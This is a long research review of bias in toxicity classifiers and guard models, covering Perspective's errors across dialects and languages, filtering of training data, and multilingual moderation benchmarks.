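Accurate labels don't prevent this. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, a page for machine learning students, says that Jigsaw had checked the annotators' labels for accuracy before users discovered the problem. Even if every hostile comment about gay people is labeled correctly, the classifier will still learn the wrong association if the dataset has too few ordinary comments about them.

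Dixon and colleagues therefore added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, which they assumed to be harmless, to the training data. They chose the passages so that the balance of toxic to harmless text for each overused word would match the rest of the data. They also matched the passages by length, because toxic comments tend to be short. As a control, they trained other models with 4,620 random passages.

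They tested the models on 77,000 artificial sentences, half of them toxic, made by putting identity terms into templates such as "I am a ___ person, ask me anything". They measured AUC, the chance that a random toxic sentence scores higher than a random harmless one. AUC rose from 0.952 to 0.960 with the chosen passages and fell to 0.946 with the random ones, while accuracy on ordinary comments hardly changed. The gain is modest, but the control models did not improve, which is good evidence that the mix of training text caused at least part of the bias.

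The fix works only for words that somebody thinks of. The team listed 51 identity terms by hand, and a group unfamiliar to the people making such a list gets no extra text.

### Drag queens and white nationalists

Adding neutral sentences about gay people to the training data also does little to help a classifier score the way some gay people talk to each other. Linguists use the term "mock impoliteness" for insults that friends exchange as a sign of closeness, and some have argued that it helps LGBTQ people cope with hostility from others. Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021), in *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?*, ran tweets by prominent American drag queens through Perspective, which rated a significant number of their accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists. The researchers read the tweets and found conventionally offensive words that meant something else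 in the conversation.

The comparison combines over-flagging with missed harm. A white nationalist who writes calm, grammatical prose about demographic change may use few of the words that raise the score, so his account would get a low toxicity score even if Perspective scored the drag queens correctly. A joke between friends doesn't usually drive anyone away, so it isn't toxic under Jigsaw's published definition. The drag queens' scores are easier to defend if the tweets are judged as messages from a stranger, since many of them would then be rude.

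### A Hindi insult at a threshold of 0.7

In *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media*, Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues (2021) looked for similar errors outside the West. They illustrated the problem with four pairs of English sentences relevant to India. The last column uses Jigsaw's recommended threshold.

| Sentence | Score | At 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| "You are a Tamilian!" | 0.74 | Toxic |
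| "You are a Californian!" | 0.17 | Not toxic |
| A prayer for Muslims who are suffering | 0.67 | Not toxic |
| The same prayer, for "people" | 0.36 | Not toxic |
| A complaint about one-sided "presstitutes" | 0.18 | Not toxic |
| The same complaint, about "prostitutes in the press" | 0.71 | Toxic |
| An obscene Hindi insult, followed by "let it go!" | 0.10 | Not toxic |
| The equivalent English insult, followed by "let it go!" | 0.97 | Toxic |

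"Presstitute", a blend of "press" and "prostitute", is a slur for journalists that is common on Indian social media. A Tamilian is a person from India's Tamil-speaking south.

With a threshold of 0.7, a moderation system would delete the remark about being Tamilian and publish the Hindi obscenity. No other threshold solves the problem. A threshold low enough to catch the Hindi sentence, below 0.10, would also mark the other seven as toxic, including the one about being Californian. A threshold of 0.75 would allow the remark about being Tamilian, but also the complaint about prostitutes in the press.

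The same problem would affect benchmark results. If a language model answered every prompt in RealToxicityPrompts with the Hindi sentence, its measured chance of producing at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries would be 0%, compared with 100% for the English version.

Ghosh and colleagues chose these pairs as illustrations, so the pairs don't show how common such errors are. Rieder and Skop did not list Hindi among Perspective's languages in 2021. But the sentences are mostly English with one Hindi word, a mix many Indians use online, and a site that moderates English comments would probably have sent them to the English classifier.

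For a more systematic test, the researchers took 73 million tweets from India, Pakistan, Nigeria, Ghana, Jamaica, Mexico and the Philippines. They looked for words that were unusually common in one country's toxic tweets, as scored by Perspective, and found several hundred per country. They then put each noun or name into 33 template sentences in place of "person" and recorded how the score changed. The words fell into four groups:

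- General insults such as "moron" gave every sentence a high score.
- Words such as "Muslim" and "feminist" raised the scores of fairly neutral sentences, which suggests that Perspective treated the words themselves as signs of abuse.
- Some local slurs, including "presstitute", raised the score only weakly.
- Other words had almost no effect. Many were harmless, but "congi", a slur for supporters of India's Congress Party, was among them.

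The team then asked 25 people in each country how offensive the words were. In India, raters found words like "Muslim" no more offensive than words that had no effect on the score, which confirms the over-flagging. They found the local slurs more offensive, though less so than the general insults. In Nigeria, however, raters found the group with "feminist" and "Africans" slightly more offensive than the group the researchers had taken for under-detected slurs. The first group also contained words like "maggot" and "junkie", which may explain part of the result. The researchers take the result as a reason to ask local people before calling a score an error.

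### German

Perspective gave German text inflated scores for years, even though German is a major language with plenty of digital text and Jigsaw supported it early. Nogara and colleagues collected about 2.7 million random tweets from 11 European countries. The median score was 0.075 in Germany, Austria and Switzerland and 0.023 in the other countries.

Higher toxicity scores for German tweets could simply mean that German speakers are ruder on Twitter, so the researchers machine-translated 10,000 German tweets about Covid vaccines into English and scored both versions. The German version typically scored 0.085 higher. For Italian tweets, the gap between the original and its English translation was close to zero.

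The difference matters most at high thresholds, which few tweets reach. At a threshold of 0.7, a moderator would remove ten times more tweets in German than in English translation. Nogara and colleagues also conclude that the bias grows with a tweet's German score, since that score is strongly correlated (0.9) with the gap, which is the German score minus the English one. Random error in the German score would therefore produce some correlation by itself, which makes their conclusion less convincing.

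Machine translation may also soften insults. To check, the team translated Italian tweets into both German and English, and the German versions again scored higher. They also compared German and English summaries of more than 12,000 Wikipedia articles. The German summaries scored higher too, although they are unlikely to be ruder than the English ones.

The classifier's scores formed a smooth curve in the other languages, but in German a few exact values kept recurring. The ten most common scores, to eight decimal places, accounted for over 10% of the tweets from German-speaking countries. The researchers suspected that letters such as ä and ü caused these spikes. But Swedish tweets, which use some of the same letters, had no spikes, and German tweets without special letters did. The researchers couldn't link the spikes to particular words either.

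This pattern looks more like a technical fault than a cultural difference in manners, but it affects German speakers the same way in either case. It also casts doubt on earlier comparisons. An analysis of Telegram messages about the QAnon conspiracy theory, for example, used Perspective and found German messages more toxic than English ones, but some of that difference may come from the classifier. Comparing a chatbot's German and English answers with Perspective would have the same problem.

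### One day on Twitter

Sentence pairs can reveal a classifier's errors, but they don't measure how it performs on the text people actually post. In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested classifiers on a random sample of tweets from 21 September 2022, with 20,000 tweets in each of eight languages and another 20,000 from each of four countries where English is the main language on Twitter. Three annotators followed detailed guidelines to label each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral. On average, only 0.7% were hateful.

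The test concerned hate speech, so the researchers used Perspective's "identity attack" score instead of its toxicity score. They ranked the tweets from highest to lowest score and measured *average precision*. This is the average, over all hateful tweets, of the share of tweets ranked at or above each one that are hateful. If the only two hateful tweets rank first and fourth, the shares are 1/1 and 2/4, and the average precision is 75%. A random ranking would get about 0.7% in this dataset.

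| Tweets | Perspective | Best open-source hate speech classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 10.2% | 5.8% |
| English | 10.1% | 9.0% |
| French | 37.7% | 16.0% |
| German | 18.8% | 19.3% |
| Indonesian | 11.1% | 3.5% |
| Portuguese | 14.5% | 3.1% |
| Spanish | 34.1% | 11.6% |
| Turkish (not supported by Perspective) | 6.5% | 1.9% |
| United States | 12.3% | 9.8% |
| India | 42.9% | 7.8% |
| Nigeria | 8.6% | 30.9% |
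| Kenya | 9.1% | None available |

Perspective did badly, averaging about 18% across the twelve samples, but it beat the open-source classifiers, many of them from academic research, in nine of the eleven comparisons. It also beat two small general-purpose language models, Llama 3.1 and Aya 23, in every sample. Tonneau and colleagues attribute its lead to Jigsaw's focus on performance with new, real-world text. Perspective lost in Nigeria partly because the HateDay guidelines drew on the definition and instructions behind the winning Nigerian classifier, which hints at how much a shared definition can matter.

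Perspective scored much higher on the usual English tests than on real English tweets, where it got 10.1%. It reached 95.1% on HateCheck, a set of short sentences that researchers wrote to test hate speech classifiers, and 58.9% on a collection of academic datasets. Hate is far more common in the test collections than on Twitter, where there are between 2.5 and 19 offensive but not hateful tweets for every hateful one. About a third of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample were offensive but not hateful. With the best classifier, people would have to review at least 10% of all tweets to catch over 80% of the hate.

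Scores do not fall steadily with distance from the United States. Tonneau and colleagues report that the best classifier for each language scores an average of 23.1% for European languages and 9.3% for the other three. But English does no better than Arabic or Indonesian, and French and Spanish account for most of the gap. India has the highest score of all, even though Ghosh and colleagues had found that Perspective missed several Indian slurs.

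The researchers attribute a classifier's good performance to a match between the targets of hate and those that academic datasets cover. This match had a correlation of 0.76 with performance, while the amount of labelled data made no significant difference. Much of the hate in American tweets is political hate, which the datasets neglect. In Indian tweets, 41% of the hate is religious, mostly against Muslims. The word "Muslim" raises the toxicity score, so a harmless prayer can be flagged. If the word also raises the identity attack score, it may push hateful Indian tweets towards the top of the list.

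These figures are rough. Kenya had only 31 hateful tweets, so moving a few of them up or down the ranking would change its score a lot. Average precision also tends to be higher where hate is more common, as in India, where it made up 1.7% of tweets. The sample also covers only one platform on one day.

### What outsiders can't find out

Together, these studies leave little doubt that Perspective treated some languages and groups differently, but they mostly can't show why. For example, several studies have found that Perspective scores African American English too high. Annotators may have misread the dialect, as Sap and colleagues' 2019 experiment suggests they often do. The instructions may have led them to mark anything that sounded rude, or the training comments may have contained the dialect mostly in quarrels. Each explanation predicts the same high scores, and Hartmann and colleagues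 conclude that nobody outside Jigsaw can distinguish between them.

With the training data, researchers could test whether the labels, the annotation guidelines or the choice of text caused a classifier's abnormal scores for a dialect. Speakers of the dialect could relabel the same comments, and if a classifier trained on the new labels gave normal scores, the old labels were at fault. Changing only the instructions to annotators would test the guidelines, and adding everyday conversation would test the choice of text. Dixon and colleagues could run this last test for the word "gay" because they had the comments. But their figure of 3% counts comments that annotators called toxic, so part of it could come from annotators who were too quick to object to any mention of gay people.

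Nogara and colleagues couldn't look inside the model, but they ruled out umlauts as the cause and found no sign that particular words were to blame. The right remedy depends on the cause. Hiring German annotators would be sensible if Americans had misjudged German manners, but it wouldn't fix a software fault.

### Silent retraining and the end of the service

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time, partly to reduce biases like these. Users couldn't stay with an older version, and Jigsaw said it couldn't announce every update. The 49% drop in toxic prompts mentioned earlier comes from Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*. They rescored RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023, over two years after its release. But their table shows a fall from 21,744 toxic prompts to 11,676, which is 46%.

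After rescoring, the four toxicity bands, which had started with 25,000 sentences each, ranged from about 5,000 in the top band to nearly 49,000 in the bottom one. Later studies that kept the old labels for "toxic" prompts therefore used one version of the classifier for the prompts and another for the continuations. Pozzobon and colleagues found that this made models look less toxic than when one version scored both.

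Retraining Perspective also changed how models ranked. HELM, a Stanford project that runs many language models through the same tests, included RealToxicityPrompts and scored each model's outputs with Perspective when it added the model. In April 2023, when HELM was only about six months old, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored outputs of all 37 models. The share of toxic outputs changed for 13 models, and 24 changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd place.

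The new scores may well be more accurate, if the update removed false alarms. But a company that tested its old model in 2020 and its new one in 2023 could have reported a large safety improvement that came entirely from the classifier update. Pozzobon and colleagues advise researchers to rescore old outputs whenever they compare them with new ones.

That advice will soon be impossible to follow with Perspective. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will remain active until 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw will not help users move to another tool. Jigsaw attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool. Hartmann and colleagues found 61 papers that used Perspective to evaluate language models and 50 that used it to study online discussion. Once the service closes, nobody will be able to check the scores in those papers or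 score a new model on the same scale.

If researchers published their models' outputs, others can score old and new outputs together with a different classifier. This gives a fair comparison between the models, but it doesn't reproduce the original result. If the researchers published only the scores and the company has since withdrawn the model, others can't make this comparison.

Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets so that people can compare future classifiers with Perspective. The archive has no scores for text that nobody submitted in time. It also leaves out the texts themselves for copyright and privacy reasons, and some of the original posts may no longer be online. The group has asked Jigsaw to release its models for each language and its annotation guidelines. Without them, researchers will probably never know why a German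 encyclopedia entry scored higher than an English one.

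## What happens when the same classifier filters training data and grades models?

If developers use the same classifier to filter a language model's training text and later to grade the model, the grade can't reveal the classifier's errors. Harmless text that the classifier wrongly flags is missing from the training data, so the model is less likely to write anything similar, and its score improves. There is decent evidence that some filters remove more text in minority dialects and that detoxified models handle those dialects worse. But the size of the effect depends heavily on how strict the filter is, and nobody seems to have traced an error from filtering through training to grading.

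### How researchers used Perspective

Hartmann and colleagues searched three databases of academic papers to find out how far research had come to depend on Perspective. They found 768 records, removed duplicates and irrelevant results, and obtained the full text of 397 papers. Hartmann then classified each paper by hand, mainly from the passages around each mention of Perspective. The tool was used or studied in 229 of them. Most of the others had used Jigsaw's public datasets but not Perspective itself. The team found another 12 papers by tracing the sources of the datasets in its archive, for a total of 241.

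| Use of Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| As a baseline to compare with other classifiers | 83 |
| To evaluate language models | 61 |
| To measure toxicity in online discussion | 50 |
| To filter training text | 29 |
| As the subject of a critique | 18 |

As a check, the team had a language model classify the same passages. Its decisions matched Hartmann's 97% of the time on whether to include a paper, but only 80% of the time on the type of use. Hartmann reread the papers where the decisions differed and changed three labels.

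The counts add up to 241, so each paper has a single label, although a paper can use Perspective both to filter training text and to evaluate the resulting model. The table therefore doesn't show how many papers did both.

It also leaves out whatever companies do without publishing. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) reviewed 55 technical reports on language models in *What Are They Filtering Out?* and found that developers had become less open about how they filter harmful text. The reports they reviewed for GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3 didn't mention a method. It is therefore hard to say how many current models were trained on text filtered by a toxicity classifier.

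### How the loop works

The loop that Hartmann and colleagues describe goes roughly like this:

1. Developers score a large collection of web text with a classifier and drop whatever scores above a threshold.
2. Researchers use the same classifier's scores as labels to train new classifiers, or to build tools that steer a model away from toxic text.
3. Developers train a model on the remaining text and may steer it with those tools.
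4. The original classifier grades the model, either directly or through a benchmark that relies on its scores.

Google and DeepMind have both reported filtering with Perspective. RealToxicityPrompts often supplied the final grade.

A classifier's errors can improve a model's grade. Suppose two models each write something harmful in 2% of their answers. The first learned from unfiltered text and writes 10% of its answers in a dialect. The classifier wrongly flags a fifth of the harmless answers in that dialect but makes no other mistakes. The second model learned from filtered text and never uses the dialect. The classifier flags about 4% of the first model's answers as toxic and 2% of the second's. The second model looks twice as safe, although their answers differ only in the use of the dialect.

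The 83 papers that used Perspective as a baseline can have a milder version of this problem. Toxicity labels in test datasets usually come from the same annotation scheme as Perspective's training data. A high score then shows that Perspective has learned the scheme, but not that the scheme measures toxicity well.

### What a word list removed from C4

The best-known figures on filtering and dialect concern a list of forbidden words, a much cruder tool than Perspective. Google trained its T5 models on C4, a large public collection of English web pages. C4's makers dropped every page that contained any word on the list, originally compiled to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions. This removed about 30 million of 395 million pages.

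In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared C4 with a version that had been through every filter except the word list. They assigned each page to the most likely of four varieties of English, using a statistical model that other researchers had trained on 60 million tweets and US census data.

| Variety of English | Pages removed by the word list |
|---|---|
| African American | 42% |
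| Hispanic-aligned | 32% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

The team also sorted 100,000 of the removed pages by topic. Only 31% fell into largely sexual groups, while others were about medicine, science, law or politics. Among identity terms, the list was most likely to remove mentions of sexual orientations. In a small sample of pages that mention "gay", 36% were neither offensive nor sexual, as were 22% of those that mention "lesbian". The other pages in the sample were the kind of text the list was meant to remove.

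The 42% figure is less reliable than it looks. For *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked three native speakers of African American English to check 1,054 pages that the same dialect model had picked out. The speakers found features of the dialect in 45% of the pages to which the model gave a probability between 50% and 60%, but in only 23% of those it rated above 90%. Many of the rest were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The word list clearly removed a lot of text with vocabulary typical of the dialect, but the removal rate for ordinary writing by its speakers could be higher or lower than 42%.

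Deas and colleagues also ran 16 newer filters on web pages, including filters for language, toxicity and quality. Thirteen gave African American English lower average scores than mainstream English, which makes them more likely to remove it, but average scores don't show how many pages a developer would lose at a particular threshold.

### When does a difference in removal rates matter?

Suppose 10% of the documents in a collection are in a dialect. A filter wrongly removes 10% of these and 5% of all other documents. The filter is twice as hard on the dialect, but the dialect's share of the collection hardly changes. If *s* is the share before filtering, *d* the removal rate for the dialect and *o* the rate for other text, the new share is:

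*s*(1 − *d*) / [*s*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *s*)(1 − *o*)]

With these numbers, that is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.855), or about 9.5%. The table repeats the calculation with the rates Dodge and colleagues measured for African American and White-aligned English, and then with an invented strict filter.

| Removed from the dialect | Removed from other text | Dialect's share afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 9.5% |
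| 42% | 6.2% | 6.4% |
| 80% | 40% | 3.6% |

The first and last filters both remove the dialect at twice the rate of other text, but the dialect's share of the remaining text depends on how much of each survives. Under the mild filter, 90% of the dialect and 95% of the other text survive, so the dialect's share falls only slightly. Under the strict one, 20% and 60% survive, so the dialect loses almost two-thirds of its share. A filter that removes 6.2% of other text would have to remove about 56% of the dialect to halve its share.

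A second filter can reduce the share further. If it had the same removal rates as the C4 word list and acted on what was left, the share would fall from 6.4% to 4.1%. Developers often use several filters, but some catch the same pages, which makes the combined effect smaller.

In the real C4, the dialect's share was far below 10%. Deas and colleagues found that it was 0.11% without the word list and 0.07% with it. Because the share was already tiny before the list removed about a third of it, most of the shortage must have other causes, such as what people publish on websites and C4's earlier filters. One of those filters dropped any page to which a language detector assigned less than a 99% probability of being English.

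### What filtering did to the models

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind come closest to testing the loop in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021). They scored C4 with Perspective, removed pages that scored above a threshold, trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on the rest, and graded it with Perspective. The table's last column shows the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries when the prompt was not toxic.

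| Filter threshold | Pages kept | Chance of a toxic continuation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 44% |
| 0.2 | 85% | 28% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 20% |
| 0.05 | 22% | 17% |

These thresholds are far below those researchers usually use for grading. At 0.1, the filter removed 43% of C4, so even a moderate difference between dialects could matter. Welbl and colleagues did not report how many pages it removed in each dialect.

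They measured the effect of filtering by *loss*, which shows how badly a model predicts each next piece of a text. The unfiltered model already had a higher loss on tweets in African American English (5.53) than on White-aligned tweets (4.77), and filtering widened this gap. It also created a gap between sentences about female and male actors, which had almost equal losses before filtering (3.414 and 3.412). Among the ethnic groups, text about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss before filtering and the largest increase afterward.

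Human raters confirmed that the detoxified models wrote less toxic text, but they judged most of the continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75 after strong detoxification to be false alarms. Among the most strictly filtered model's continuations that scored above 0.5, 30% contained the word "gay". A safer model normally has a higher share of false alarms, but the easiest way for a developer to lower the score further would be to make the model avoid that word.

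The grades for dialect were misleading too. When the most filtered model was given tweets in African American English to continue, Perspective rated at least one continuation toxic for 22% of them, compared with 14% of White-aligned tweets. Human raters found little difference between the two, although they saw only 100 continuations of each kind. Filtering the training data with Perspective apparently didn't stop it from penalising the model for how it continued the dialect. Its scores would favour a model that continued such tweets in mainstream English.

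For part of the study, Welbl and colleagues tried to avoid using Perspective for both filtering and grading. They filtered a model's outputs with a separate classifier, but they trained it on Civil Comments, whose labels Jigsaw had commissioned. They filtered the training data with Perspective because it best matched the score they would be graded on. Choosing a filter this way is a sensible way to get a good benchmark result, but it is also the habit that worries Hartmann and colleagues.

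### Detoxifying a model after training

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, by Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), which is often cited alongside this work, tested four ways to detoxify GPT-2 after it had been trained. One method trained it further on non-toxic comments. The others used a classifier or a second language model to steer its word choices or select the least toxic of several outputs. All four methods relied on labels from Civil Comments. Hartmann and colleagues cite the paper to support their claim that filtering with Perspective removes minority text from training data, but the paper did not test that kind of filtering.

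They measured *perplexity*, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so a higher value again means worse prediction. One steering method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless White-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mention minority identities. Another method had an adjustable strength. Perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on White-aligned English before detoxification, and almost 400 times as high at the highest strength shown. The gap grew steadily as the strength increased, though few people would use a model at the highest setting.

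Crowdworkers also compared the detoxified models' continuations with those of the original GPT-2. The detoxified models did worse when the prompt was in African American English, and they tended to change the subject.

Although they were studying biased toxicity data, Xu and colleagues used Perspective to decide which of their test tweets were harmless. The test therefore left out any harmless tweet that Perspective wrongly flagged, so the damage to the dialect may be greater than they measured.

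### Newer work on filtering

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models with 1.5 billion weights each on text selected in different ways. Removing text that Perspective scored as toxic made the models produce less toxic output, again as measured partly by Perspective itself, but also made them worse at other tasks. Filtering for quality improved performance but increased toxic output. Toxic text was not always low in quality in their data, where books were the most toxic kind of text.

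The best evidence against these worries comes from Stranisci and Hardmeier, who tested seven filters on web sentences mentioning well-known people, grouped by gender and by Western or post-colonial origin. With a threshold of 0.8, Perspective removed 0.13% of the mentions of Western women and 0.11% for each of the other three groups, which has practically no effect on any group's share. Filters that select text resembling Wikipedia or pages shared on Reddit removed between 11% and 45%. But the test counted mentions of famous people, not writing in a dialect, and its threshold was far more lenient than those in the DeepMind study.

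A follow-up, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, by Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), examined sentences flagged by at least one of four filters. The C4 word list flagged 77% of those that mention transgender people and 49% of those that mention cisgender people. Because every sentence had triggered some filter, these figures are weak evidence of how much of all such text a developer would lose. Two linguistics students would have kept 88.5% of the filtered text in a sample of 500 sentences, though the researchers chose the sample to include many disputed cases.

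The word list also agreed moderately with two of the three guard models in the study. Different companies can therefore make similar mistakes at the start and end of a model's development, even if no classifier does both jobs.

Some researchers now doubt that developers should filter out toxic text. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small models on C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. Models trained on more 4chan text wrote more toxic text before any steering, but they also formed a clearer internal representation of toxicity, which made them easier to steer away from toxic output. After steering, some were less toxic than models trained on C4 alone. Mohri and Duchi (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, found that using no quality filter works best with enough computing power. If both results hold for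 the largest models, developers will have less reason to use the filters that start the loop. However, adding 4chan posts would not restore any missing dialect, and Li and colleagues still graded their models with RealToxicityPrompts and Perspective's definition of toxicity.

### The missing experiment

Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that their case for a self-reinforcing loop rests on qualitative evidence and their survey of papers. As of December 2026, no study appears to have traced one error from an annotator's label through a classifier and a filter to a trained model and its grade. Welbl and colleagues studied the later steps but did not test where Perspective's errors came from. Stranisci and Hardmeier measured what filters remove and left the effect on trained models to future work.

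The experiment would not be very expensive by current standards. Researchers could train one classifier on dialect speakers' labels and another on outsiders' labels for the same comments. They would filter the same collection of text with each classifier, train a small model on each filtered version, and have both classifiers and a group of the dialect's speakers grade both models. If the loop works as described, the outsiders' classifier will give a clearly better grade to the model trained on text it filtered, while the speakers will find the two models about equally harmless.

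## Do language models used as moderators and judges avoid these biases?

Language models avoid some of these biases. The best recent ones find harmful text in several languages far more reliably than Perspective did, and they can follow a written definition of harm. But they still confuse hate with harmless text that resembles it, their performance can collapse in a particular language or script, and models differ in the standards they apply to the same answer.

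### Who writes the definition now?

Perspective scored each text by itself. A guard model usually reads a user's message together with the chatbot's answer, and reports whether either is unsafe and why. An LLM judge is a general model that answers questions given in a prompt. Both can use context, so they might correctly interpret "They should all be killed" as referring to faulty experiments.

Early guard models learned to detect a particular list of harms. Meta introduced Llama Guard in 2023, and *PL-Guard* (2025), a safety benchmark for Polish, describes it as having 14 risk categories and supporting eight languages. Meta trained it on its own categories, but companies could put others in its prompt. *SafePyramid* (2026) explains that newer systems are built to apply whatever written policy they receive, so a company can ideally change the rules just by editing the text. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard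 technical report* (2025) describes two such models. ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* presents it as an advantage that organisations don't have to adopt OpenAI's rules.

The definition of harm therefore comes from whoever writes the policy. A forum in Amman could forbid sectarian provocation and allow swearing, without hiring annotators or training a model. But a company that writes one English policy for fifty countries still imposes its own norms on all of them. *BabelSafe* (2026) takes its policies from regional AI regulations in their original languages, so its norms come from lawmakers.

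Small choices of wording in a judge's prompt can change which answers count as unsafe. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) used GPT-4o to judge chatbot answers in 12 South Asian languages. Its English prompt defines an unsafe answer as one that is "factually incorrect, harmful, offensive, manipulative, or misleading". One of the harmless test questions asks for the capital of Kerala, so an answer that named the wrong city would count as unsafe. The prompt has separate labels for safe answers and refusals, but its definition of "safe" includes appropriate refusals, so a polite refusal to explain shoplifting fits both labels.

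A model may also fail to follow the policy closely. When Korre and colleagues changed the definition of hate speech, Llama 3's answers changed, but not in the direction the definitions implied. *LPG* (2026) similarly reports that guard models that write out their reasoning freely tend to use the policy only superficially and fall back on what they learned in safety training. *SafePyramid* treats as an open question whether guard models can apply policies reliably, especially when rules depend on each other. For example, one rule might forbid a slur while another allows members of the group to use it about themselves. A model that applies only the first rule will flag the same posts that a list of forbidden words would.

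Language models used as moderators still rely on thresholds. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) lets users choose which categories count as unsafe, partly because existing benchmarks label text by inconsistent criteria. Its model gives each verdict a confidence score based on the probability of the first token in its answer, and users set the cut-off.

### What guard models learn from

PolyGuard shows how English judgements reach other languages. Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *PolyGuard*, trained the model on 1.91 million examples in 17 languages. About 1.47 million of them, or 77%, are machine-translated examples from WildGuardMix, an English dataset of prompts and chatbot answers. The team prepared these as follows:

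1. Llama Guard 3 and GPT-4o assigned the English examples to harm categories from the MLCommons list.
2. The dataset's existing safe/unsafe labels and a third model, Llama 3.1, settled disagreements.
3. Two translation models produced versions in the other 16 languages.
4. Each translation kept the label of its English original.

GPT-4o alone labelled the other 430,000 or so examples, which are real conversations between users and chatbots. Sex crimes and sexual content are the two largest categories in these conversations, whereas non-violent crimes and hate are the largest in WildGuardMix.

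People checked only 50 examples per language, with three annotators judging the English and translated versions of each separately. The majority labels for the two versions agreed at 0.94 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement between the annotators was only 0.46. Translation therefore rarely changed whether people found a text harmful, but speakers of the same language often disagreed. The check also can't reveal harms that are common in Poland or Thailand but absent from the English original.

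On a test set made from other WildGuardMix examples, the main PolyGuard model reached an F1 score of 87.1% for harmful requests, compared with 68.0% for Llama Guard 3. This test favours PolyGuard because its text and labels were produced in nearly the same way as the training data. Kumar and colleagues also trained one version only on translations and another only on real conversations. On this test, which also consists of translations, the first version averaged 85.0% and the second 64.7%. On a group of outside multilingual benchmarks, both scored about 74.6%.

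Code-switching also lowered PolyGuard's score a little. In one test, its F1 fell from 94.1% on English prompts to 88.6% on prompts that mix languages, while Perspective's fell from 53.8% to 32.5%. Perspective still did better on the English part of RTP-LX, a toxicity test closer to the task Jigsaw built it for.

Safeguards have generally been weaker in low-resource languages than in English. Mustafa and Wu link this gap to safety training that relies mostly on English data.

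### Harmless look-alikes and hate without slurs

To test whether a system depends on particular words, researchers can give it harmless text that contains them and hateful text that doesn't. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reports an October 2026 test of this kind on five freely available systems in eleven languages. The test used HateCheck, the English test sentences on which Perspective had scored well, and Multilingual HateCheck, for which native-speaking experts wrote or validated sentences in ten more languages.

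They compared two kinds of sentence:

- Harmless look-alikes, between 882 and 973 per language. These include neutral mentions of a group, replies that quote hate in order to condemn it, and swearing for emphasis. The English set also has reclaimed slurs, as in "We fought hard for queer rights."
- Hateful statements without slurs, profanity or explicit insults, between 138 and 145 per language.

The main measure was again AUC, this time for ranking hateful statements above harmless look-alikes. The researchers compared it with the balanced accuracy of individual native speakers who had labelled the same sentences. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of hateful sentences labelled correctly and the share of harmless ones labelled correctly. It equals AUC for a system that answers only yes or no, so the comparison is reasonable.

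The table shows six of the eleven languages and four of the five systems. The fifth system, a list of offensive words, did no better than chance. Qwen3Guard is a family of guard models from 2025 that reportedly covers 119 languages. It was tested here in two sizes, 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters.

| Language | Native speakers | Toxicity classifier | Small Qwen3Guard | Larger Qwen3Guard | PolyGuard |
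|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Spanish | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Polish | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| French | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Arabic | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system did reliably worse than native speakers, by 6 to 55 points. Three of the four exceptions are in French, where native speakers called 55% of the supposedly harmless sentences hateful. They evidently disagreed with the official labels, which made their scores easier to match.

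Larger guard models did much better in nine of the languages, with an average AUC of 0.81 compared with 0.65 for the small Qwen3Guard. But they were hardly better in Arabic or romanised Hindi, so the differences between languages were larger. The next table shows the effect on individual sentences.

| Language | Larger Qwen3Guard: hateful flagged | Harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hateful flagged | Harmless flagged |
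|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 91% | 26% | 99% | 61% |
| Arabic | 37% | 29% | 84% | 69% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 23% | 20% | 60% | 57% |

In romanised Hindi, both models flagged hateful sentences only slightly more often than harmless ones. PolyGuard had training data in Hindi and Arabic, so including a language in the training set was not enough. The alphabet may partly explain the Hindi result, because many people type Hindi in Latin letters online, while translation programs normally produce Devanagari script. The older toxicity classifier separated hateful from harmless Hindi sentences better than any guard model, which suggests that romanised text is not inherently too hard to classify.

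The word list flagged 52.7% of the harmless English sentences but none of the harmless Hindi ones. Its Hindi entries are in Devanagari, so it matched none of the Hindi sentences and missed all the hateful ones too. An audit that measured only over-flagging would wrongly suggest that the list treats Hindi speakers best.

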